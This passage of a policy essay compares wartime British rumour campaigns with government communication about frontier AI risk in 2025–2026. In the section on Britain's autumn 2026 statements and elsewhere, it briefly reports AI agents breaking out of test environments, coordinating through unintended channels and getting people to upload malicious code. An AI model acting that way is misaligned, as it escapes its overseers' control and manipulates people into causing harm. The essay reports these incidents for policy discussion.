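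A short public silence can be sensible until engineers have repaired the portal, but that is no reason to hide the weakness from the government. The people who run the portal have to know about it first, and they may also need to warn patients.

The *Lancastria* suggests a better procedure, in which reporting to the government and publication follow separate timetables:

1. Under a legal duty to report, the company tells the government within a few days, even if it does not yet understand what happened.
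2. A named official decides whether to delay publication and writes down the reason. Stopping further attacks would count, but sparing the public another piece of bad news would not.
3. The delay ends on a fixed date unless the official renews it.
4. If the news gets out first, the government confirms what it knows that day.

Some companies might rightly object that a short deadline would send the government many false alarms, so the rules should say how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. But a false alarm that stays inside a government office does far less damage than a real breach that ministers discover three months late.

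The word "minor" may well have been accurate, but on its own it has the same weakness as "damage was slight", because anyone whose records were in the system will want to know whether the agent saw them. Giving the number of records involved, or a range, would reassure people more. If investigators had no number yet, they could give the date they expected to have one.

### Who should speak about AI

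Polls suggest that no obvious speaker starts with the standing that the BBC had in 1941. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 9% of British adults said they trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. Control AI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, paid for the poll, but a poll with a friendlier sponsor would probably not have found majority trust either.

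Governments do better, though not everywhere. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Americans were split, with 44% trusting the United States to do so and 47% not. Independent experts seem to have an advantage. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety. About seven in ten chose independent experts, well ahead of government or the companies.

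None of these pollsters asked whom people would believe if something went wrong. People might trust a body to regulate or test AI without trusting its account of a disaster. The polls also came before the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have raised or further lowered trust in executives who called for a slowdown.

Independent scientists are appealing spokespeople because they can explain how a model got out of a test environment and have no ministerial career to protect. But they disagree with one another, many have worked for AI companies or taken their money, and they cannot commit a government to anything. Joubert's experience also suggests that if a government uses a respected scientist to deliver its own hopeful message, listeners will blame the scientist when the hope fails. A scientist who agrees to speak should be able to examine the evidence first and refuse to read out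 any line it does not support.

A safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models, has seen more of the evidence than most academics and can give a single account of it. But few people have heard of these institutes, and they may not be fully independent. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, belongs to the same department that promotes the technology industry. An institute would have a reputation to draw on in an emergency if it routinely published its test results beforehand, including those that embarrass its own minister. If the public first hears from it during a crisis, it will sound like any other official.

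Ministers start with less trust than scientists, but only they can say what the government will do. If only scientists gave a warning, people would wonder why no minister had appeared and whether the government disagreed. Voters can also remove ministers for getting it wrong, which gives ministers' statements a weight that experts' statements lack. But their conflict of interest over AI makes them poor judges, at least in public, of whether an incident was minor.

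The company involved in an incident usually knows the most about it and knows first. It should publish the technical facts, because nobody else can do so as quickly and customers may need them to protect themselves. But it should not be the only source, because a company has reasons to make an incident sound small, and sometimes to make its models sound powerful, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is shaping its account.

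The division of labour that the War Cabinet imposed in 1941 would suit a serious AI incident fairly well. The company would hand over its evidence, the institute would say what had happened and what remained unknown, and the minister would say what the government was doing about it. They would need to agree on the facts before speaking, because listeners in 1940 did not distinguish between official speakers, and an error by one would reduce trust in the others too. They could still disagree on other matters. If the institute's scientists thought the danger greater than the minister did, it would be better for both to tell the public so on the first day than for the disagreement to come out later in a resignation letter.

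## Responding to rumour, alarm and dissent

In July 1940 the Ministry of Information asked the public to help suppress talk that was false, gloomy or useful to an enemy, treating all three as one problem. Churchill dropped the campaign twelve days after it began.

### The first campaigns against careless talk

At first the government worried mainly about spies. From October 1939 a committee of officials looked for ways to stop people discussing military secrets in public. Fox's *Careless Talk*, a history of the campaigns, describes the committee's early work as careful and understated. By the middle of November the government had sent 541,000 posters to hotels and pubs. The Ministry of Transport promised to improve the lighting in railway carriages on long night journeys, so that passengers would read instead of talking to strangers.

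A larger campaign followed in February 1940, with more than 2.25 million posters. About a third were cartoons by Cyril Bird, who drew under the name Fougasse. His most famous designs show Hitler and Göring eavesdropping on ordinary people's gossip. Fougasse thought scolding people made them feel "innocent and injured", and that fear closed their minds. He kept his figures generic so that they could stand for anyone, including the reader.

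People liked the "Careless Talk Costs Lives" posters, but that doesn't prove that anyone talked less. Advertisers borrowed the slogan to sell cheese and boot polish, and somebody named a racehorse Careless Talk. A *Daily Mirror* writer took the posters to heart because they were "funny, and not dictatorial or pompous". But the armed services complained that gossip was too dangerous a subject for jokes, and Mass Observation found that people enjoyed another slogan, "Be like Dad, Keep Mum", without taking it seriously.

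The cartoons at least gave little offence, unlike three short films that Ealing Studios made for the same campaign. The films ran in 2,000 cinemas, with a potential audience of 20 million. In all three the spy was a worker, such as a barman or the owner of a café, and in two of them the gossips were working class. In one, a factory worker's stupidity killed a scientist who lived in a beautiful large house. Mass Observation reported that audiences disliked the films' "essentially upper and middle class attitude". Its reports on audiences were often impressionistic, but the films clearly put the blame on workers.

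### The Silent Column

Rumours multiplied in May 1940 as German armies advanced through the Low Countries and France. Mass Observation found that the most common subject was the "fifth column", meaning enemy agents hidden among the population. About nine million people were listening to Lord Haw-Haw. General Ismay, Churchill's chief military assistant, reported that rumour had done disastrous damage to morale during the Dunkirk evacuation, and Churchill ordered stronger publicity against it.

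Officials expected an invasion, so it was reasonable to worry about rumour. But Home Intelligence had reported in May that most rumours came from "idle, frightened suspicious people", and frightened people who lack news tend to invent their own. The Ministry of Information could have concentrated on giving the public more news, but officials decided that people wanted "not so much words of comfort as words of command".

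Duff Cooper launched the campaign in a broadcast on 11 July. He said that people who spread gloom were enemies, though probably unintentional ones. Newspaper advertisements then invited every patriotic citizen to join "Britain's Silent Column", whose members would not pass on rumours and would stop others from doing so. The advertisements described types to watch for, including Mr. Glumpot, Miss Leaky Mouth, Mr. Knowall and Mr. Secrecy Hush Hush. They told readers who overheard careless talk to take out an old envelope and start writing down what the speaker said.

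Mr. Secrecy Hush Hush might have known when a convoy was sailing, but Mr. Glumpot only thought the war was going badly, which was true in July 1940.

Meanwhile the courts were using emergency regulations to punish people for defeatist remarks. The Ministry of Information's report for 23 July mentions a man fined for saying "this is a capitalist war in defence of dividends", although the communist *Daily Worker* was still free to publish. In South Yorkshire, the authorities prosecuted a prominent councillor, apparently for calling the former prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, a traitor and blaming him for Britain's lack of preparation. The *Manchester Guardian* reported that police had raided the home of a respectable Labour Party member and confiscated a book about agricultural policy. The newspaper accused the Ministry of inciting "a sort of amateur Gestapo movement".

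In London, Home Intelligence found "vigorous protests from all classes" about the campaign against defeatism, and the "Gestapo idea" was widespread. One person said, "I'm afraid to open my mouth." Some working-class Londoners who were not defeatist feared that the campaign showed the government was nervous. By 15 July the MOI was already placing what it called "corrective hints" in the media to undo the campaign's effect.

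On 23 July an MP named Lindsay asked the prime minister whether the silent columns, the regulation against spreading gloom, and arbitrary arrests were insulting the public's loyalty and intelligence. According to Hansard (1940), Churchill replied that the campaign was well meant but had not looked so attractive "when this idea was put down in black and white", and had now passed into "innocuous desuetude". He had asked the Home Secretary to review every sentence imposed for loose or defeatist talk, and to reduce or cancel it if the speaker clearly had no wish to weaken the country's defences. He thought that "silly vapourings" were best answered on the spot by more robust people present.

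Churchill refused to withdraw or amend the regulation itself, and did not mention that he had ordered the stronger publicity. The MOI felt, with some justification, that it had been unlucky.

### What did the harm

Home Intelligence tried to find out how many people the campaign had annoyed. On 26 July, three days after Churchill's answer, the Ministry of Information reported that fewer than 10% of employees at one large aircraft factory and fewer than 5% of people in one village had heard of the Silent Column. The prosecutions, however, were "a general topic of conversation".

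The courts therefore probably did more harm than the advertisements. People could easily miss an advertisement or laugh at Mr. Glumpot, but a fine for a remark they might have made themselves was memorable and frightening.

The evidence for this is thin. One factory and one village cannot represent the country, and Home Intelligence gave no percentage for the people who had heard of the prosecutions. The press was also attacking the MOI over the campaign, so the ministry had reason to welcome a finding that hardly anyone had noticed the campaign. Three days earlier, the MOI had listed both the campaign and the prosecutions among the causes of the government's falling reputation, along with tea rationing and several others.

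The prosecutions also made the campaign look worse to people who knew about it. A request to write down a neighbour's remarks, which might seem silly where people can speak freely, is more alarming when magistrates are fining people for what they say. Some Londoners found the connection sinister.

The campaign also missed many of the people whose talk was dangerous. It discouraged gloomy talk through characters such as Mr. Glumpot, but observers in London reported that servicemen were giving away too much about their regiments and stations, and that civilians were trying to stop them.

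The campaign seems to have made some people more careful. The MOI's Cambridge office thought the campaign had curbed irresponsible talk, and workers at a factory in Mitcham became very guarded whenever anyone mentioned the war. But Home Intelligence depended on people talking freely to its contacts. If everyone had become as guarded as those workers, the government would have known less about what people feared.

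Prosecutions for disclosing information continued without a similar outcry. In the first nine months of 1943 the courts convicted 54 people of breaching the relevant regulation and sent 13 of them to prison. By then most publicity was aimed at the armed forces and concerned military secrets. The public may have accepted punishment for leaking secrets more readily than punishment for pessimism, but people were also less anxious in 1943 than when they expected an invasion.

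### Did the backlash bring people together?

Fox argues that the Silent Column had an unintended benefit. When people protested that it was un-British to police conversation, they were also deciding what they were fighting for. In her view, this "ultimately strengthened national bonds".

The protests shared a defence of privacy, free speech and the right to grumble, which people contrasted with Nazi Germany. Fox also cites a Mass Observation report from September 1941, which found that people strongly associated Britain with liberty and tolerance. Some even praised inefficiency, because they thought efficient officials were likely to be officious.

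If the backlash strengthened these bonds, people should have felt more united after July 1940 than before. The 1941 report cannot show this because it came fourteen months later, after the Blitz, and Fox gives no earlier result to compare it with. Some reports from July 1940 suggest the opposite, since the Cambridge office blamed the campaign for an "absence of neighbourliness". Fox says that the protesters drew on values they already shared, and in 1924 Stanley Baldwin had called grumbling a national habit. The protests are good evidence that people believed in free speech but weak evidence that the campaign strengthened that belief. Their belief in liberty also had limits, since 43% of people in a July 1940 poll wanted to intern all enemy aliens, whether or not they were dangerous.

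Even if Fox is right, officials could not expect the same result today. Nearly everyone in Britain in 1940 wanted the same side to win, so a clumsy ministry could annoy people without dividing them. Liberals and conservatives in the United States already disagree about whether AI might end humanity. An official who insults people for worrying about it is more likely to deepen that disagreement than to unite the country against the official.

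### "Doomers" and hoaxes

The Trump administration has names for people who worry. It coined "panican" for those who push back, according to The Irish Times' *The world is in peril. Don't worry about it, they say* (February 2026). "Doomer", an older slang word, refers to people who fear an AI catastrophe. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, blamed public distrust of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

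Officials used stronger language after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

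Sacks could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger, because an orchestrated warning can be true. Coxon said in his defence that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. This is some evidence that he was not after money, but it is not evidence that AI could kill everyone.

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes a slightly better reply from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He too was dismissive, saying it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", but he added that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Critics can argue with that more usefully than with the word "hoax", for example by asking how the market would stop a company from losing control of a model.

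Officials who mock a fear may later come to share it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider. The president's posts in September show that any change of heart was incomplete. Still, an official who has mocked a danger for a year will find it awkward to ask the public to take it seriously.

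If the wartime evidence is a guide, penalties for speaking would do more harm than insults. Sacks came close to proposing such a penalty when he wrote that Anthropic must pause its plan to sell shares to the public until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. Investors need to know whether the claims are true, and an investigation would be a better response than a nickname. But if one employee's warning can delay a company's share sale, other companies will have a strong reason to keep their employees quiet.

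### Calling sceptics irresponsible

A government that believed the warnings might be tempted to treat sceptics in the same way, by calling them irresponsible or suggesting that the industry was paying them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has already used the word "irresponsible" about the other side. According to Chen's *UN experts rebut AI "doomsday" talk* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Huang told CBS that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030.

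Huang makes his money from AI chips, so a minister could dismiss him as easily as Sacks dismissed Coxon. The minister would do better to ask what evidence could justify a 0% estimate. Nobody has evidence that completely rules out a catastrophe, and the minister can say so without mentioning Nvidia's profits.

Many sceptics also worry about AI. The researcher Gary Marcus regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse or redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. An official who caricatured either of them as a complacent Mr. Knowall would be wrong, and might lose two allies on other AI risks.

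### The UN panel and apocalyptic language

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI criticised how people were talking about its risks. Hürriyet Daily News published the news agency AFP's report of the event as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Asked about statements such as Coxon's, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should work out what they know and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people had long described AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that didn't matter.

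These members were speaking for themselves, although the headline could suggest that the panel had sided with the sceptics. Barral also works for a company that builds frontier AI. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, had issued his own extinction warning in May. In New York he asked for a rational discussion that included both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. The panel itself had warned of catastrophic risks less than three months before, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

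Bengio also made the most useful suggestion for officials, which was to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it. Scientists know that AI models broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026. The idea that more capable models could permanently escape human control is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about it. A government can state both, as long as it makes clear which is which.

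### Correcting exaggeration fairly

Officials should correct exaggerations. If people believe that scientists have predicted the end of the world by 2030, some may decide that nothing can be done, and many will distrust the next warning once 2030 has passed without catastrophe. A government that says nothing about a false claim may also seem to confirm it.

Exaggerations often start with careless retelling. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Global Times translated "could" with a Chinese word closer to "will". It also reported in its headline that UN experts had rebutted the doomsday talk, when they had mostly criticised its tone.

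Lists of probabilities cause a similar problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% alongside Elon Musk's of about 20%. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction, so it is not directly comparable with estimates of the chance that everyone dies. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, said that anyone giving such figures was "really just making a wild guess".

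Before replying, an official has to decide what kind of statement it is. The Silent Column failed to do this.

| Kind of talk | Example from 1940 | Example about AI | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret that would help an attacker | A soldier names his regiment's station | An engineer publishes an unrepaired flaw in a power company's software | A narrow law, with its reasons explained |
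| A factual claim that may be false | Goebbels plans to live on a certain English estate | An AI agent has shut down a hospital | Check it and publish the result |
| A forecast or opinion | Britain is losing the war | AI will probably kill everyone, or certainly will not | Publish the evidence and argue, without penalties |

The categories can overlap. An employee who reveals that a company's AI model escaped during testing may be disclosing a secret, but the public may need to know it. A law should protect the technical details that an attacker could use and leave the employee free to report the danger.

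Suppose that newspapers are reporting that AI researchers expect everyone to die by 2030, and that the government has asked its safety institute to look at the evidence. A minister could reply:

> Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some reports have misreported "could" as "will". Several researchers at those companies share his fear. Others, including Gary Marcus, know of no realistic way for it to happen. Nobody can calculate the probability. An international scientific report published earlier this year found that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of human control. Since then, AI models have broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The government has asked the AI Security Institute whether the finding still holds, and will publish its answer.

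The reply corrects one word and doesn't comment on Coxon's character or motives. It admits that other researchers agree with him, which a listener could find out in a few minutes anyway. It gives the reassuring finding but also says that the evidence has since changed. A minister who left out the break-ins would also be exaggerating, but towards reassurance, which most governments find more convenient than alarm.

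The minister's office could send Coxon a draft before publishing it, without giving him a veto. He might spot a mistake, and he would find it harder to complain later that the government had misquoted him. The office should do the same for Huang if the minister is correcting his 0% figure.

Criticism of a warning can be blunt without being personal. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. The objection is fair whatever his motives were, and a government is better placed than one former employee to answer it.

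Most gloomy talk needs no official reply. Kenneth Clark, the art historian who directed the Silent Column campaign for the MOI, described defeatist talk and jokes in his handwritten notes on the anti-gossip campaigns as an ingrained English reaction to difficulty. He thought the government should interfere with them as little as possible, and considered the free exchange of thoughts and imaginings "both useful and good".

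## What governments have said about frontier AI

Ministers have warned publicly about frontier AI since 2023, and the wartime record suggests how to judge those warnings. People need to know what the danger is, how likely it is (or that nobody can tell), what the government is doing, and whether they should do anything themselves. The government's policy also has to match its words. In 1941 people judged the danger of gas partly by whether the government ordered them to carry masks.

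### Britain and the Bletchley summit, 2023

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He added that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity might lose control of AI completely. In one of the risk assessments the government published at the same time, the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence, though it noted that many experts thought this very unlikely.

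Sunak then said that loss of control was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He explained that experts disagreed and that some thought it would never happen, which was an honest answer about likelihood. But the remark about sleep urged people to stay calm, and "right now" left them to wonder when they should start worrying. He could have told them instead there was nothing they needed to do.

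His policy matched his words fairly well. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework" and set up an AI Safety Institute to test their models. He declined to rush into regulation, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Without regulation, the institute depended on companies agreeing to give it access.

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both signed, and getting them to accept that warning was an achievement. The signatories also admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do, but they committed themselves to little beyond research, cooperation and more meetings.

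### The experts' report and the renamed institute

The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. Governments nominated experts to advise on it, but independent writers controlled the content and made no policy recommendations. That independence makes the report useful to a minister who wants a source other than the government. But because the report recommends no policies, a government can welcome it without acting on it.

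The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt unnecessary or useless measures, but waiting may leave them unprepared for the danger. The dilemma remained after another year of research, because the 2026 edition could not settle how likely a loss of control was.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyber attacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute kept studying loss of control, so the change was smaller than it sounded. But "security" makes most people think of an attacker, and an AI system could escape control even if nobody attacked it.

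### Britain in the autumn of 2026

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the summer's incidents to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the day before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to his *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), one AI agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some agents had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

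Narayan included an incident at the government's own AI Security Institute, though an official protecting the institute's reputation would have been tempted to leave it out. He also gave the mitigating facts, such as the reduced safeguards in some tests. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and still believed it after they reached the real internet.

He was much vaguer about the future. He wrote that if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". Those words could describe anything from a power cut in one city to the collapse of the country. He did not say how likely this was, or that the likelihood was unknown. His list of measures was specific, and included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

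Two weeks later Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that safety and security were the government's "overriding priority" and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", meaning it had not chosen one. In October he promised more safeguards in a speech. Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

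In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous activity. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

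The latest British statement came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee of MPs. He warned that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Beyond that point, AI could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or control. He did not say what catastrophe such an AI might cause.

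Burnham gave no likelihood either, but he had the AI Security Institute publish the letter in which it had briefed him. The institute's directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which was dated the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham let the public compare his words with his advisers' within a day, whereas the War Cabinet kept the Bethnal Green report secret for almost two years.

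Two claims in the statement could cause trouble later. Burnham's office said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which is untrue, since some people in the industry had predicted rapid progress for years. Burnham also linked his warning to a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, saying that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not finished their work, and if they conclude otherwise, critics will use the mistake against the whole warning.

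The government promised £500 million more for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures would help if an AI system attacked a hospital, but would not stop a company from building an AI that improves itself. On that risk, Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten noted that his government had until then been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe (Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*).

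### The United States

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. But that July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyber attacks and help with making weapons, and recommended that the government test for them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

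Trump's own remarks were very different. Asked on 10 September 2026 whether he was concerned that AI might cause human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (National Memo, 2026, *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*). He was clear about which danger he took seriously, but he offered no evidence against the risk of extinction, and a president's intelligence cannot prevent a model from escaping a test environment.

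On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. In the same speech he promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order adopting the new name (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although the order binds only government agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*).

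Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and many extinction warnings are about that kind of AI. If the word now also covers a chatbot that answers tax questions, an American official who needs to warn about the more dangerous kind will need another word for it.

Days after his party's losses in the November elections, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and wrote that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brought. Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, notes that several winning Democratic campaigns had opposed data centres. On 28 November Trump (2026) wrote "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" and complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal still used the old term.

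Some members of Congress take the danger more seriously. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers without setting any binding federal safety standards.
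- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Until one passes, they show what some legislators want but do not protect anyone. They still go further than any warning from the White House, because proposing a power to block a model implies that some models might be dangerous.

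### China and the European Union

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

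Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, so the essay is better evidence of what they may now say than of what the Chinese public has heard. Foreign readers may suspect that China wants to persuade its rivals to slow down. Domestic action would be a better sign of sincerity. That month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. But in August 2025 the government had set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

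The European Commission's record is almost the reverse of Britain's, with stronger laws and weaker public explanation. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the researchers' one-sentence statement on extinction to the European Parliament. In May 2025 she said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "already next year", and a group of scientists later asked her to retract the claim. The EU's AI Act is more careful, but few members of the public will ever read it. Its preamble lists possible dangers of the most capable models, including help with making weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control".

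Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties, mostly ones that concern uses such as hiring and credit, not frontier models. If the investigations begin, the Commission will have an obvious occasion to tell Europeans what it fears.

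### Promoting AI while warning about it

Narayan's statement of 7 September began with economic growth, medicine and Britain's determination to "seize that opportunity" before it turned to the agents that had escaped. Burnham created a Cabinet committee, which he chairs, both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage it safely. In August Trump said data centres would make communities "successful and rich" (ABC News, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026). According to Transformer, senior American officials have discussed taking government stakes in the big AI companies. If the government took such stakes, a frank warning could reduce the value of its own shares.

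A government can sincerely believe both that AI will cure diseases and that it might cause a catastrophe. But listeners may suspect a minister of playing down the danger to protect investment, or of exaggerating it to win a prominent role at a summit or more money for a department.

The United States has dealt with a similar conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. Britain could likewise move its AI Security Institute out of the department that promotes the technology industry, and give its directors a legal right to publish their findings. This would give the public a second official source of information whose budget does not depend on attracting data centres, though some conflict would remain because a prime minister is responsible for both growth and safety.

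Ministers could also admit the conflict of interest by saying, for example, "The government uses these companies' products and wants them to invest here." The admission would do ministers little harm, and opponents will mention the conflict anyway.

### False alarms

If a government warns of a catastrophe that does not happen, people may ignore the next warning. Trump already used this argument in September, when he dismissed the warnings about AI as coming from "the same people" who had made earlier predictions of doom, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

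The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from weather warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings used to be false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter 1998), a study of how coastal residents responded to repeated hurricane evacuation orders, found that earlier false alarms made little difference to who left.

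One possible reason for the difference is that people can see on the news that a hurricane only just missed them, while a tornado that never forms leaves nothing to see. A narrowly prevented AI catastrophe would also be invisible unless the company or the government disclosed it. Publishing near misses, as Narayan did, therefore helps protect the credibility of later warnings.

Another problem is that a correct warning about AI will usually look false. Suppose the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, a figure that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has called "not unreasonable", according to Constantin. Nine times out of ten, the decade would end without an extinction. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 1% a year, so a sceptic who checked after twelve months would almost always find that nothing had happened. Officials should explain this when they give the warning,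 because an explanation given afterwards will sound like an excuse.

False reassurance can also do harm. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian town of L'Aquila, a senior civil protection official told a journalist that the situation was favourable and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people, and a court eventually convicted the official of manslaughter. Although he could not have predicted the earthquake, he could have said that nobody could rule one out. Sunak's remark about sleep was safer because he had just described the danger and the disagreement about it.

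### The case for saying less

A cautious official could make a good case for saying very little at present. Experts disagree about the danger, and most citizens can do nothing about it. A warning might also frighten investors. Global share prices fell to an 18-month low after the November elections, amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI down, and many people's pensions depend on those shares. Rival states might also infer from a warning that a decisive capability is close. And since false alarms can damage governments' credibility, they should wait until tests show something definite. Until then they can press companies in private and strengthen the country's defences.

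The argument about credibility is the best of these, because nobody can easily restore trust during an emergency. The argument about markets is weaker, because investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation and would react to a new law however quietly ministers introduced it. If the danger is real, hiding it would also leave savers holding shares worth less than they thought. As for rivals, they can already read the companies' own warnings.

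A government that waits for definite evidence assumes it will have enough time to act once the evidence arrives. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. In September, Dario Amodei worried about what AI agents might be able to do within six to twelve months. He may well be wrong, but if he is right, a government that waits for proof may not have time to act.

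Private pressure is also unlikely to stay private. Employees have already resigned in public, and reporters would soon ask why ministers had kept quiet about meetings with worried executives. Burnham avoided this problem by announcing that he had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and pressed them on how concerned they were.

The case for saying less does justify some restraint about guesses and technical details, but it does not support leaving out the danger.

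### Which statements fare best

| Statement | Danger | Likelihood | Government action | Request to the public | Fit with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023 | Weapons and loss of control | Unlikely; experts disagree | Testing institute, no new law | Not to lose sleep | Good |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental | Hard to predict | Research and more meetings | None | Good, but it promised little |
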